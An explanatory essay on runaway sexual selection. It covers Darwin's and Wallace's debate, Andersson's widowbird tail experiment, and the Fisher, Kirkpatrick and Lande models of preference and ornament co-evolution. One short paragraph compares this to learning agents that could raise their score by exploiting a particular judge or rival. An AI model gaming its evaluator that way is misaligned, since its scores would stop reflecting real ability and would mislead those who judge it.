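# Runaway sexual selection and costly display, in animals and in competing learning agents

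## Sexual selection and the puzzle of costly displays

Sexual selection is selection that arises from differences in success at getting mates or fertilisations. Biologists usually treat it separately from selection for survival, because it can favour traits that do not help an animal survive and may even shorten its life. The peacock's train is the standard example. Charles Darwin proposed the idea in 1859 and set it out at length in 1871. It remained controversial for about a century, largely because few of his colleagues believed his claim that female animals choose their mates by appearance.

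### Darwin's puzzle

Natural selection, as Darwin first described it, accumulates inherited differences that help their bearers to live. A peacock's train seems to do the opposite. The bird has to grow it, drag it about and take off with it, while the peahen manages well without one. In *To Asa Gray*, an April 1860 letter to the American botanist, Darwin wrote that the sight of a single feather from the train "makes me sick!" The eye had once troubled him in the same way, but he had got over that, and now small details of structure made him uncomfortable.

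Darwin already had the outline of an answer. *On the Origin of Species* (1859, text at Darwin Online) contains a short passage on a struggle between males for females, in which the loser does not die but leaves few or no offspring. Its first examples are weapons and armour, such as the stag's horns, the cock's spurs and the lion's mane, which Darwin took for a shield. The peacock's train has no such obvious use, and Darwin explained it briefly when he discussed birds. He thought their contests were often more peaceful, with males displaying and females choosing the most attractive. Twelve years later, *The Descent of Man* divided the sexual struggle into fighting between males and choice by females, and argued for female choice at length.

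In both kinds of sexual selection, the rivals belong to the same sex, usually the male. In a contest, they drive one another away or kill one another, while the females stay passive. In mate choice, they try to charm the females, who select "the more agreeable partners". An ornament is a trait or behaviour that affects mating success through mate choice, and a preference is a chooser's tendency to mate more readily with individuals that have a particular form of an ornament. Antlers that only help win fights are therefore weapons rather than ornaments, though the same structure can be both.

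The Argus pheasant astonished Darwin more than any other case. He wrote that the male's great plumes prevent it from flying, and that the male displays them only in courtship. The plumes have shaded spots that look like balls lying in sockets. Darwin traced a series of markings from simple smudged spots to this pattern, and argued that females had produced the change by preferring the more highly ornamented males over many generations. He had little direct evidence for such preferences. He noted that ornaments tend to appear in only one sex, at maturity, and often just for the breeding season, and that males take great care to show them to females. He also had a report of several peahens that were kept from a male they admired and went a whole season without a mate rather than pair with another.

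### Why a trait that shortens life can spread

An individual's fitness is roughly its chance of surviving to breed multiplied by the number of offspring it leaves if it survives. Suppose a plain male has an 80 per cent chance of reaching the breeding season and then fathers two young, giving him a fitness of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. An ornamented male has only a 50 per cent chance, but he fathers four young because females prefer him, so his fitness is 0.5 × 4 = 2.0. The ornament spreads even though it kills many of the males that carry it. With these survival rates, ornamented survivors must father more than 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 times as many young as plain ones for the ornament to spread.

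Mate choice changes the next generation's traits only if sons resemble their fathers. Kokko, Jennions and Brooks (2006), in *Unifying and Testing Models of Sexual Selection*, write the change in a set of traits over one generation as Δz = Gβ + u. For a single trait, G is the genetic variance (how much individuals differ because of their genes), β is the strength of selection on the trait, and u is the change due to mutation. If G is zero, even a strong female preference for long tails will not make tails longer in the next generation.

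### Who chooses

Biologists define males as the sex with the smaller gametes, so a pregnant seahorse is still male. Small gametes take few resources to make, so abundant sperm compete for far fewer eggs, and a male's success depends heavily on how many females he mates with. In the textbook account, males also gain more by deserting their young to look for new mates, because they invest less in each breeding attempt and could in principle breed faster. This leaves many available males for each available female, so females can be choosy.

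One step in this argument is faulty, because every offspring has one father and one mother. Where the sexes are equally common, the average male cannot leave more offspring than the average female, whatever his potential. Kokko and colleagues credit the biologist David Queller with pointing this out in 1997 and with suggesting two ways to fix the argument. First, a male is often unsure that the young are his, which lowers the value of caring for them. Second, males who have mated are not average. If females favour certain traits, a male who has mated once is likely to mate again, so he loses more than his partner does by staying to care for the young. In later models, the cost of breeding matters most. If that cost is higher for females, males may compete harder for mates even when available females outnumber available males.

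Female choice is common but not universal. In phalaropes, small wading birds, the males incubate the eggs and tend the young, and the brighter females compete for males. Stanford University's *Sexual Selection* (Paul Ehrlich, David Dobkin and Darryl Wheye, 1988) notes that the painter Audubon mislabelled the sexes of his phalaropes. *Endless forms of sexual selection* (Lindsay and colleagues, 2019) stresses that both sexes of a species may choose and both may compete, provided that potential mates of each sex differ enough in quality to make choosing worthwhile.

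### Wallace's objection

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, at first accepted sexual selection but later rejected the part that depends on female choice. In an 1877 essay, he attributed males' bright colours to their greater vigour. He observed that colours fade in sickness, deepen in health, and are strongest in the breeding season, when vitality peaks. He saw no evidence that females admired the display or even noticed it. The hen and the peahen go on feeding while the male displays, and Wallace suspected that males won mates by persistence.

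Darwin and Wallace even drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Darwin had collected many accounts of people shooting one of a nesting pair and finding that the survivor had a new mate within days or hours. One man shot thirty-five starlings at a single nest in one season, and the nest still produced a brood. In *Descent of Man*, Darwin asked why all these spare birds had not already paired with each other, and suggested that perhaps some of them had failed to please a potential mate. Wallace thought that accidents constantly left widows and widowers in about equal numbers, so that practically every bird found a mate and bred, which would mean that dull males were at no disadvantage.

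In *Darwinism* (1889), Wallace argued that natural selection weeds out the unfit so rigorously that choosing mates for ornament must be "utterly nugatory", unless the most ornamented males are also the fittest in every other way. If they are, he wrote, the choice is "altogether superfluous".

The first half of the dilemma holds only if fitness depends almost entirely on survival. When some males get several times as many mates as others, a less viable male can leave more young, as the arithmetic above shows. Wallace's objection is stronger where each male gets one mate and all pairs raise similar broods. Darwin saw this difficulty and suggested that the most vigorous females breed first and take the most attractive males, who would also tend to be vigorous.

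Even if female choice adds nothing to the explanation of male vigour, it may still benefit the female greatly. If plumes track health, a female who attends to them gets a healthier mate. Wallace came close to this idea when he wrote that plumes, as an outward sign of maturity and vigour, would necessarily attract her. Biologists now call such a trait an honest signal, meaning that its size or form reliably reflects the quality the receiver cares about. Lindsay and colleagues remark on the irony that arguments first made against female choice resemble later theories of it. In *Darwin Versus Wallace*, Davis and Arnocky (2022) find that evolutionary psychologists still mostly side with Wallace and assume that whatever is attractive must indicate quality.

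Darwin described a taste for beauty but did not explain why selection should produce one. The geneticist R. A. Fisher later tried to fill this gap by letting preference and ornament evolve together. Nobody had also settled the more basic question of whether females in the wild choose mates by ornament at all.

### The widowbird experiment

The Swedish biologist Malte Andersson first wanted to test this with peacocks. He looked for a site in Sri Lanka in 1979, but the birds displayed in jungle full of elephants and wild buffalo, and he was not keen to alter the train of an unwilling peacock, as he recalled in an interview with Sridhar (2017), in *Revisiting Andersson 1982*. He chose the long-tailed widowbird of the Kenyan highlands instead. The male is a small black weaverbird with a tail about half a metre long, which he shows off in slow flights over his grassland territory. The females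 are brown and short-tailed. Several may nest in the tall grass of one male's territory, so an observer can count his mates by walking through it in parallel lines and looking for nests.

Andersson caught nine matched sets of four territorial males. In each set, he cut one male's tail to about 15 centimetres and glued the removed feathers to another's tail, lengthening it by about 25 centimetres. The other two males were controls. One received only leg rings. Andersson cut the other's tail and glued it back at its normal length, in case the operation itself affected the birds. He then counted the nests with eggs or young in each territory.

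The four groups had not differed in mating success before the operation. Afterwards, according to Macmillan Learning's *Figure 15.9 Sexual Selection in Action*, males with lengthened tails did about twice as well as the controls, and males with shortened tails did about half as well. The result for the lengthened tails is the firmest. Andersson (1982) reports in *Female choice selects for extreme tail length in a widowbird* that these males had higher mating success than males with normal or shortened tails.

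Female choice explains this pattern much more simply than contests between males do. Contests could have produced it if a short tail had made a male easier to evict, but males with shortened tails held their territories as long as the others. According to the Stanford University essay, rates of display flight and territorial encounters did not change significantly either. Rivalry may still have played some part, because males that held territories for equally long may not have held equally good ones.

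The females also favoured tails well beyond the normal length, so something other than female preference limits the widowbird's tail to half a metre.

Andersson acknowledges that he had no DNA tests, so a nest in a male's territory may have held another male's young, and that the experiment was too short to show what females gain by choosing long tails. He told Sridhar that by 2016 nobody had studied mate choice in this species again, although studies of many other birds had found that males with larger ornaments mate more. Fitness also depends on survival, which the nest counts did not measure, so they do not show how much a long tail reduces a male's chance of surviving.

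### Costly, arbitrary, exaggerated, useless

Four properties of ornaments are easy to confuse. An ornament is costly if it lowers its bearer's survival, or the number of young he can raise with a given number of mates, compared with a smaller version of the same ornament. It is arbitrary if the chooser can learn nothing from it about its bearer except that he is attractive. It is exaggerated if it is far larger or more elaborate than the same trait in the other sex or in close relatives. It is useless outside mating if it does not help with feeding, escape or the care of young.

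These four properties require different evidence. Exaggeration can be shown by measurement: the long-tailed widowbird's tail is about 50 centimetres long, while that of the fan-tailed widowbird, in the same genus, is about 7. Showing a cost requires comparing how bearers of larger and smaller versions of the trait fare. Arbitrariness is the hardest of the four to show, because it requires ruling out a link with anything a chooser might care about.

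The peacock's train is exaggerated, but it may be only a small burden. Davis and Arnocky cite work in which the train did not appear to reduce the bird's ability to move, and other work suggesting that its colours are inconspicuous to most of the mammals that hunt birds, whose eyes have only two types of colour receptor. Neither result covers the resources needed to grow the feathers, so this conclusion is provisional. Male barn swallows' tails are modest beside a peacock's, but when the biologist Anders Møller lengthened them, the birds caught smaller prey and their plumage showed signs of a poor diet.

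An ornament that is costly and has no practical use can still carry information about the animal that bears it. The biologist Amotz Zahavi argued that the cost is what makes a display reliable. The peacock's train does not help him find food, but in one study that Davis and Arnocky describe, males with longer trains were in better bodily condition. They also did better on one marker of immune function but worse on another, so it is not obvious what a peahen would learn from the train.

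An ornament can also be arbitrary while it is still small and little burden to the male. In the Stanford University essay, Ehrlich, Dobkin and Wheye imagine ancestral widowbirds living beside a related species with slightly shorter tails. Females that preferred slightly longer tails would have avoided mating with the wrong species. If the related species had then disappeared, the preference could have persisted even though it no longer served this purpose. The three thought it more likely that long tails reflect a male's genetic quality, but they conceded that the data could not exclude the leftover preference. They also describe an ornament that is not exaggerated. Female Arctic skuas on Fair Isle, off Scotland, prefer males of the dark and intermediate colour forms, although dark skuas have no more plumage than pale ones.

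Sexual selection can also favour things that take work to produce but have a practical use, such as nests that shelter eggs. In the red bishop, a relative of the widowbirds, males build the nests. *Male nest building but not display behaviour directly influences mating success* reports that the number of nests a male built was the only thing that determined his breeding success, even after allowing for display and territory size. The nests are not strictly ornaments, though, because females seemed to settle at random among those available. The researchers attributed the differences between males to competition among them, which consisted largely of nest building.

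A similar question arises for learning agents, which are programs that adjust their behaviour to earn more reward: when does competition build general ability, and when does it only produce a better display? If the reward depends on a judge's approval or on beating a rival, an agent can improve its score by acquiring an ability that is useful elsewhere, just as a nest is useful beyond attracting a mate. It can also improve its score by acquiring something that works only on that judge or rival.

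## How a preference and an ornament drive each other up

Andersson's experiment did not explain why females evolved a preference for long tails. In many species with showy males, the male contributes only sperm, so a female's preference does not affect her own survival or the number of young she raises.

Fisher argued that a mating preference can spread without benefiting the chooser, an idea he sketched in 1915 and returned to in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930). Mate choice brings the genes for preference and ornament together in the same animals, so when the ornament spreads, the preference spreads with it. Biologists call this joint evolution the Fisher process. Runaway is its unstable case, in which preference and ornament move ever further from their starting values.

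According to *A Guide to Sexual Selection Theory* (Kuijper, Pen and Weissing, 2012), biologists doubted Fisher's argument for decades because it drew a far-reaching conclusion from indirect effects and was only verbal. Russell Lande and Mark Kirkpatrick supplied the mathematics in 1981 and 1982.

### How the two sets of genes come together

The process needs some preference to start. According to *Evolution of Mating Preference and Sexual Dimorphism* (Lande and Arnold, 1985), Fisher suggested that early preferences were useful. If males with slightly longer tails survived better, a female that chose them would have had fitter sons. The rest of the argument does not require the early preference to have been useful. It could instead have been left over from telling one species from another, as in the Stanford essay's story about the widowbird.

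Once enough females share the preference, ornamented males get more matings and leave more sons, who inherit the ornament. The daughters of choosy mothers tend to inherit the preference. A son can also carry his mother's genes for the preference, and a daughter her father's genes for the ornament, without displaying the trait. Genes for the preference and the ornament therefore occur in the same individuals more often than they would by chance. This association, called genetic covariance, arises even if the genes lie on different chromosomes.

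Once genes for the preference and the ornament tend to occur together, whatever favours the ornament also favours the preference. Biologists call this indirect selection. The preference spreads because of the genes it occurs with, not because it benefits the female. As the preference spreads, ornamented males gain a larger mating advantage, which strengthens the indirect selection on the preference.

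A teaching example from UC Santa Cruz illustrates the first step with numbers. Suppose there are 100 ornamented males, 100 plain males, 100 choosy females who mate only with ornamented males, and 100 other females who mate equally often with either kind. The ornamented males get 100 matings from the choosy females and 50 from the others, for a total of 150, or 1.5 per male. The plain males get 50 matings, or 0.5 per male.

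The following figures hold if the ornament costs nothing, the two genes start out independent, and each offspring inherits each gene from one parent or the other at random. In the offspring, the ornament gene rises from 50 to 62.5 per cent. The preference gene stays at 50 per cent overall, but 55 per cent of animals with the ornament gene now carry it, compared with about 42 per cent of those without. When these offspring mate by the same rules, ornamented males get 81 per cent of the matings. Because these males carry the preference gene more often than plain males do, that gene rises to 51.25 per cent, even though being choosy has not given any female more offspring.

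### Why a preference gene favours its own copies

Richard Dawkins imagined a gene that gives its bearer a green beard and also makes the bearer help others with green beards. Such a gene could spread because the help would go mostly to other carriers. In *On the logic of Fisherian sexual selection*, Veller, Muralidhar and Haig (2020) treat the Fisher process as a "greenbeard" effect, an interpretation Dawkins himself had suggested. The male's ornament corresponds to the beard, and mating with him corresponds to the help.

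In the second round of the example above, 55 per cent of ornamented males carry the preference gene, compared with 50 per cent of all males. A choosy female is therefore more likely than a female who mates at random to mate with a male who carries the gene that made her choosy. The gene raises the mating success of its own copies in males, although it does not increase the number of young she bears.

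Ornamented males are more likely than other males to carry the preference gene. Most animals have two sets of chromosomes, one from each parent, and Veller and colleagues show that this creates two kinds of association between the preference and ornament genes. An ornamented male is more likely to have had a choosy mother and an ornamented father, so he may carry the preference gene on the set from his mother and the ornament gene on the set from his father. They call this the trans channel, and mate choice renews it in every generation. When the male makes sperm, his two sets exchange pieces, so both genes can end up in the same sperm and pass to his young together. This exchange is the main source of what they call the cis channel.

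To separate the two channels, they ran simulations that erased the cis association in every generation. The preference still spread, though more slowly, but it did not spread in a model whose animals had only one set of chromosomes. The channels contribute about equally when the two genes are inherited independently. If the genes lie very close together on a chromosome, they seldom recombine and the trans channel matters far more, by a factor of up to 300 in one set of simulations.

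Veller and colleagues use this distinction to predict that, other things being equal, matching preference and ornament genes will be more common on Z chromosomes than on X chromosomes. Male birds have two Z chromosomes, so both channels can operate for genes on the Z. Male mammals have only one X, which rules out the trans channel for genes on the X.

### Kirkpatrick's two-gene model

Kirkpatrick (1982) reduced the process to two genes in animals that carry one copy of each. One gene makes males either ornamented or plain. The other makes females either choosy or indifferent. Let t be the frequency of the ornament version, p the frequency of the preference version, and D the degree to which the two occur together more often than chance would produce. In Kuijper and colleagues' notation, the changes over one generation are:

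Δt = ½ t(1 − t)A

Δp = ½ DA

A is the net selection on the ornament, combining its mating advantage with its harm to survival. The factor of ½ appears because only males show the ornament and only females use the preference. The equation for p has no term for a benefit of being choosy. If D is zero, the preference does not change, however strongly selection acts on the ornament. After one round of the UC Santa Cruz example, D is about 0.031 and A is 0.8, which gives the rise of 1.25 percentage points.

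Now suppose the ornament makes males only 80 per cent as likely to survive as plain ones. Suppose also that a choosy female who meets one male of each kind is three times as likely to mate with the ornamented one. Whether the ornament spreads depends on how many females are choosy.

While the ornament is rare, nearly all males are plain, so a plain male's mating success can be set at 1. A surviving ornamented male does equally well with indifferent females and three times as well with choosy ones, so if p is the fraction of females that are choosy, his success is (1 − p) + 3p = 1 + 2p. Ornamented males survive 0.8 times as often as plain ones, so the ornament spreads if 0.8 × (1 + 2p) > 1, or p > 0.125. More than one female in eight must therefore already be choosy before a rare ornament can spread.

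The ornament spreads less easily when nearly all males have it, because an ornamented male then has many equally attractive rivals. His mating success is only average and can be set at 1. A plain male still gets a full share from indifferent females and a third of a share from choosy ones, for a total of 1 − 2p/3. The ornament therefore goes to fixation, meaning that every male has it, only if 0.8 exceeds 1 − 2p/3, which requires more than 30 per cent of females to be choosy.

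When between 12.5 and 30 per cent of females are choosy, the ornament settles at an intermediate frequency. For example, suppose half of males are born ornamented and 21.25 per cent of females are choosy. Deaths reduce the ornamented share of adult males to 44.4 per cent. Choosy females give 70.6 per cent of their matings to ornamented males, and indifferent females give them 44.4 per cent. Ornamented males therefore get half of all matings, so half of the males in the next generation are also born ornamented.

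Such balance points form a straight line. If s is the loss of survival and a is the strength of preference (here 0.2 and 3), the line is

p = s[1 + (a(1 − s) − 1)t] / [(1 − s)(a − 1)],

which with these numbers becomes p = 0.125 + 0.175t. A population to the left of the line, with too few ornamented males for its number of choosy females, moves towards it as the ornament spreads. A population to the right moves back as the ornament declines. Selection does not favour any one point on the line over another.

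Mead and Arnold, in *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection*, point out that a two-gene model cannot produce a runaway, because gene frequencies cannot exceed 100 per cent and no male can be more ornamented than the ornament gene makes him. Kirkpatrick's two-gene model therefore shows that a costly ornament and a preference that brings no benefit can rise together, but not that they can escalate without limit.

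The preference often does not rise very far. Veller and colleagues simulated a version of the model with two sets of chromosomes, starting with the ornament gene at 5 per cent. Males with two copies of that gene were 20 per cent less likely to survive, and females with two copies of the preference gene preferred them to plain males by a factor of three. One copy of either gene had a weaker effect, so the preference frequency needed for the ornament to spread was not exactly 12.5 per cent. When the preference gene started at 15 per cent, the ornament disappeared. When it started at 25 per cent, the ornament soon reached fixation, and the preference stopped rising because there were no plain males left for females to reject.

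Mutation removes this limit. When 1 per cent of ornament genes mutated to the other version in each generation, in either direction, some plain males were always present, so selection for the ornament never ended. The preference gene kept benefiting from that selection and continued rising to fixation over several thousand generations.

The line of balance points also depends on the model's simple genetics. Veller and colleagues note that stable lines are typical of models with one set of chromosomes, and that most models with two sets lack them.

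### Lande's model of continuous traits

Tails vary by the centimetre, and many genes affect their length. Lande (1981) therefore followed the average ornament and the average preference in a population, assuming that both vary along a bell curve. In Mead and Arnold's version, z̄ is the average ornament, ȳ the average preference, and their changes in one generation are:

Δz̄ = ½ Gβ

Δȳ = ½ Bβ

G and β are again the ornament's genetic variance and the selection on it, and B is the genetic covariance between ornament and preference. As in Kirkpatrick's model, choosing does not lower a female's fitness, and the preference changes only through its genetic link with the ornament.

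The force β has two parts. Survival is highest at some best ornament size θ and falls away on either side in proportion to exp[−(z − θ)²/2ω²], where a larger ω means a more forgiving environment. Biologists call this stabilising selection. Mating success depends on the kind of preference. Lande considered three, of which the simplest to work with is open-ended: a female with preference y is more likely to mate with a male by a factor of e^y for each extra unit of ornament. The total force is then

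β = ȳ − (z̄ − θ)/ω².

Setting this to zero gives a line of equilibria, ȳ = (z̄ − θ)/ω², with a slope of 1/ω². For any average tail length, however harmful, some average preference balances the loss of survival. *Geography, assortative mating, and the effects of sexual selection on speciation* notes that the lines in Lande's and Kirkpatrick's models arise for different reasons. In the versions described here, Kirkpatrick's ornament lowers survival by a fixed amount, and its mating advantage shrinks as more males acquire it. In Lande's model, a given open-ended preference favours longer tails equally strongly at every tail length, while each extra centimetre lowers survival by a larger proportion than the one before.

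Dividing the second equation by the first shows that a population always moves along a path with slope B/G. Whether this path leads to the line or away from it depends on which slope is steeper. The line is unstable, and runaway follows, if

B/G > 1/ω².

When average tail length increases by one unit, natural selection against longer tails strengthens by 1/ω². The average preference also rises by B/G, through its genetic covariance with tail length. If B/G is greater than 1/ω², the net push towards longer tails is stronger than before.

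An invented population of birds shows how much the two outcomes differ. Tails are best for survival at 10 centimetres, the genetic variance of the tail, G, is 4, and ω² is 100, so the slope of the line is 0.01. The average tail is 20 centimetres and the average preference is 0.1, so the population is on the line. At that preference, a female is about 10 per cent more likely to mate with a male for each extra centimetre of tail, but a male with a 20-centimetre tail is about 61 per cent as likely to survive as one with a 10-centimetre tail. Chance then raises the average preference to 0.12.

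Suppose first that B is 0.02, so B/G is 0.005, half the slope of the line. In the first generation, the average tail grows by 0.04 centimetres. The force of selection falls from 0.02 to 0.0198 and keeps shrinking by 1 per cent a generation. The population settles at an average tail of 24 centimetres and an average preference of 0.14.

If B is instead 0.08, B/G is 0.02, twice the slope of the line. The tail again grows by 0.04 centimetres in the first generation, but the force of selection rises to 0.0204 and keeps growing by 2 per cent a generation. The average tail reaches about 32 centimetres after 100 generations and 123 centimetres after 200. The equations put no limit on this growth, but long before a real bird grew such a tail, at least one of Lande's assumptions would fail, such as the assumption that genetic variances and covariances stay constant while the averages change.

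Lande and Arnold later extended Lande's model to include the ornament's effect on females. Many of the same genes affect tail length in peacocks and peahens, so selection for longer tails in males also lengthens them in females. Lande and Arnold found that natural selection on females can slow a runaway but does not change the condition for one, provided that only mate choice links preference and ornament genes. If the line is stable, males and females first change quickly together. The sexes then diverge slowly, until females return to their own best tail length and males keep the ornament. This may explain Darwin's observation that females often have a rudimentary form of the male's ornament.

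### Drift along a stable line

A population pushed off a stable line returns to the line, but not necessarily to the same point on it. Mead and Arnold compare an unstable equilibrium to a ball perched on a ridge and a stable one to a ball resting in a valley. In their terms, a stable line is a valley with a level floor, where a ball pushed up one side rolls back down but may settle at a different spot.

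In the invented birds, for example, a small chance change in preference made tails 4 centimetres longer, and selection would not return them to 20 centimetres. Such chance changes, called genetic drift, happen in every generation of a finite population because the parents are never a perfect sample of it. Drift can move a population along the line in either direction, towards larger ornaments and stronger preferences or back towards plain males. In a simulation that Kuijper and colleagues describe, the population quickly reached the line and then drifted along it.

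Two isolated populations of one species can therefore evolve very different ornaments, even if their environments are identical and the same tail length is best for survival in both. This fits another observation of Darwin's that Lande and Arnold cite: closely related species often differ most in the ornaments of adult males, while their females and young look much more alike. Drift along a stable line can also make an arbitrary ornament large and costly, so an extravagant tail is not in itself evidence of a past runaway.

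All this assumes that choosing is free. If preferences have even a slight cost, the line usually shrinks to a single point.

### How often the process would run away

Mead and Arnold found that all of the roughly twenty models in Lande's tradition allow both stable and unstable outcomes, including models in which the ornament also indicates genetic quality. They thought stable outcomes might be more common in nature because they require less extreme genetic values. CSHL Press' *Evolution of Female Preferences*, a textbook note, likewise considers a weak genetic correlation more likely than a strong one.

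The type of preference also affects whether a runaway occurs. With an absolute preference, a female has a favourite tail length, say 30 centimetres, and likes males less the further they are from it in either direction. With a relative preference, her favourite is a certain amount longer than the average male's tail. Lande and Arnold's condition is much harder to meet for absolute preferences, because B/G must be greater than 1 plus an amount that depends on how tolerant females are and how strong natural selection is. In the simulations in *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating*, which let the genetic values evolve, Lande's condition for a runaway was not met in any run with absolute preferences.

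Xu, Lerch and Servedio (2023), in *The Fisher process of sexual selection with the coevolution of preference strength*, reach a similar conclusion mathematically. Lande treated the covariance as a fixed number that a modeller could set as high as he liked, but mate choice creates the covariance, so its size depends on how strongly females choose. For absolute preferences, they calculate that B/G settles at about half the product of preference strength and the genetic variance in preference. When selection is weak, this is normally far below 1, and they find that the line is then always stable if preference strength does not evolve. This makes runaway look much less likely for females with a favourite tail length, but it does not settle the question for females who always prefer the longer of two tails.

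Besides his verbal argument, Fisher set out a simple mathematical model of the process in letters to the physicist Charles Galton Darwin. Henshaw and Jones (2020) found inconsistencies in the model that made its numerical conclusions wrong. They corrected the inconsistencies and used numerical methods unavailable to Fisher.

The repaired model can run away, but whether it does depends on the values put into it. With some values, ornament and preference increase until selection has used up the genetic variance, and then they stop. With others, the variance holds steady and the averages grow exponentially, much as in the example with B at 0.08. With still others, the variances grow along with the averages, which then increase faster than exponentially. Lande's assumption of constant variance therefore corresponds to only one of the three outcomes of Fisher's own model.

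### Whether preferences grow stronger

A female may prefer a particular tail length, but only weakly. In most models of the Fisher process, either the preferred length or the share of choosy females can evolve, but the strength of preference is fixed. Xu and colleagues asked whether the strength would evolve too.

An extension of Kirkpatrick's model adds a third gene, which sets how strongly a choosy female prefers ornamented males. As long as mutation kept producing plain males, genes for stronger preference always replaced genes for weaker preference, however strong the preference already was. This happened because the more strongly a female prefers ornamented males, the more often her genes end up in the same offspring as the ornament.

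But this selection is extremely weak. Once the ornament has spread, nearly all males have it, so very choosy and mildly choosy females mostly choose the same kind of mate. In the fastest cases, with an unusually high mutation rate of 1 per cent, a gene for stronger preference took a little under ten thousand generations to take over. Most cases took tens of thousands of generations, and some took millions.

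Drift can easily overwhelm a force this weak. Xu and colleagues simulated finite populations in which one gene made females three times as likely to choose an ornamented male and a rival gene made them five times as likely. Both genes started about equally common, so the stronger preference would win about half the time by chance alone. The table gives the share of runs in which the stronger preference won. The mutation rate is the chance that an ornament gene changes to the plain version in one generation.

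| Population size | Mutation rate 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 500 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 5,000 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

At the two lower mutation rates, the result hardly differs from a coin toss, even with 5,000 animals. Xu and colleagues think the rates needed for a reliable increase are unrealistically high in many cases, although a rate of 1 per cent might represent an ornament that many genes can spoil.

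A low mutation rate can even undo the process. In one example without drift, half of the females were choosy at the start and the ornament reduced survival by 20 per cent. When ornament genes mutated at a rate of 1 per cent, both the ornament and the preference persisted. At a rate of 0.001 per cent, the ornament spread until almost no plain males were left, and indirect selection on the preference became too weak to offset the mutations that were slowly destroying it. As choosy females disappeared, the ornament disappeared too.

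Xu and colleagues also let preference strength evolve in a Lande-type model where females have a favourite ornament size. If natural selection favoured an intermediate ornament, preferences generally did not keep getting stronger. If natural selection always favoured smaller ornaments, preferences of middling strength were stable. When preferences were very weak or very strong, a small disturbance could set off a runaway in ornament size, favourite size and preference strength together, while a disturbance in the opposite direction could lead to females mating at random. Open-ended preferences were always unstable, but the model cannot separate their strength from their direction.

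The Fisher process therefore better explains how a preference becomes common than how it becomes strong. Xu and colleagues also left out the effort of searching for a mate and the risk of not finding one. Both are probably greatest for the choosiest females, so they would select directly against stronger preferences, which indirect selection favours only weakly.

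## Costs of choosing, and whether arbitrary ornaments persist

Lande and Kirkpatrick both assumed that females could choose mates at no cost. In reality, searching takes effort and, as Kuijper and colleagues point out, can also expose a female to predators. The cost of choice is the survival or offspring she loses by searching for and comparing males. Andrew Pomiankowski in 1987 and Michael Bulmer in 1989 showed that, in models of the Fisher process, even a tiny cost of choice eliminates both the line of equilibria and the preference.

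### Why a tiny cost matters so much

On the line, ornamented males gain exactly enough extra matings to make up for their earlier deaths. A choosy female's sons therefore leave no more young than other males do, and indirect selection on the preference disappears. Even a small cost of choosing then selects against the preference, because no indirect benefit offsets it.

Lande's equations need one more term to show this. Let γ be the direct selection on the preference, which is negative if choosier females lose offspring, and let H be the genetic variance of the preference. Then

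Δz̄ = ½(Gβ + Bγ)

Δȳ = ½(Bβ + Hγ)

On the line, β is zero, so the preference changes by ½Hγ and declines. Unless the genes for preference and ornament are perfectly correlated, both traits stop changing only where β and γ are both zero. Day (2000), in *Sexual Selection and the Evolution of Costly Female Preferences*, assumes that random mating reduces a female's fitness least. The only equilibrium is then a population in which females have no preference and males have the ornament that is best for survival. Mead and Arnold note that males are only sometimes plain at the single equilibrium. For example, if a female's senses already incline her towards red for some other reason, random mating may not be the option that reduces her fitness least.

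Take the invented birds in the stable case, with B at 0.02 and H at 0.01. Suppose a preference of y multiplies a female's fitness by exp(−cy²), with c at 0.1, so that a female with a preference of 0.1 loses 0.1 per cent of her offspring. If the population starts on the old line with 20-centimetre tails, the tail shrinks to 15 centimetres in about 430 generations and to 11 in about 1,150. If c is ten times smaller, the tail takes about 3,600 generations to reach 15 centimetres, but it still shrinks towards 10 centimetres, the best length for survival.

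Kirkpatrick's two-gene model ends the same way, with no choosy females and no ornamented males. Day, following Bulmer, calls such models structurally unstable because their main result depends on a quantity being exactly zero. But a decline lasting thousands of generations leaves time for other weak forces to act, and two replies to Pomiankowski and Bulmer rely on them.

### Mutation and migration

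Pomiankowski himself, with Yoh Iwasa and Sean Nee, gave the first reply in 1991. Random mutations in the genes behind an elaborate structure are more likely to spoil it than improve it. If mutation makes tails slightly shorter in every generation, selection has to keep lengthening them. The force β then never falls to zero, so the preference keeps receiving indirect selection that can balance its cost.

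In the invented birds, suppose mutation shortens the average tail by 0.02 centimetres per generation. If the cost c is 0.1, the population settles at a preference of about 0.1 and a tail of about 19 centimetres. If the cost is ten times higher, the same mutation supports a preference of only about 0.01, just enough to keep the tail at 10 centimetres. Mutation can therefore maintain a strong preference only while the cost is small compared with the damage mutation does. Ryabko, Vaca and Pazoca (2023) note in *Beauty beacon* that realistic rates of damage can offset only very small costs.

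Day found that migration can also maintain costly preferences. His model requires only that the best ornament for survival differs from place to place within the species' range. Males that arrive from elsewhere keep the local average away from the local optimum, so selection on the ornament never stops, and it acts indirectly on the preference too. Averaged over the whole range, the preference is still zero if random mating has the lowest fitness cost, but females prefer larger ornaments than average in some places and smaller ones in others. The model explains why costly preferences might differ between regions, but not why a species would have large ornaments everywhere.

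### Runaways and cycles despite the cost

The line collapses to a point where the forces balance, but a population need not move to that point. Hall, Kirkpatrick and West (2000), in *Runaway Sexual Selection When Female Preferences Are Directly Selected*, found that costs make a runaway less likely but still possible, if females with strong preferences mate with highly ornamented males often enough. Open-ended preferences were particularly prone to a runaway, whereas absolute preferences required very large differences between females for one to occur.

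With the cost used for the invented birds, the condition for a runaway becomes

B/G > 1/ω² + 2cH/G.

The threshold rises from 0.01 to 0.0105. The population with B at 0.08 still runs away, because its B/G of 0.02 is above the new threshold. A small cost therefore changes a stable population drastically but hardly affects an unstable one.

In a 1995 model, Iwasa and Pomiankowski found that a runaway can become an endless cycle. An ornament can grow a little with almost no loss of survival, but further growth soon becomes very dangerous. The line of equilibria therefore becomes a curve that is nearly flat around the best ornament for survival and steep further out. The population runs away along the flat part and stops when it reaches the steep part. The cost of choice then slowly weakens the females' preference, and the population slides back down the curve until it reaches the flat part.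 There it runs away again in the opposite direction, towards a preference for unusually small ornaments.

Kuijper and colleagues report that cycles can also arise without this special shape if the costs of preference and ornament are low enough. Mead and Arnold suggest that cycling might explain the variety of ornaments in newts, jumping spiders and birds that display in groups. They recommend testing this by following populations over time. A survey of living populations would not be enough, because drift along a stable line could also make them differ.

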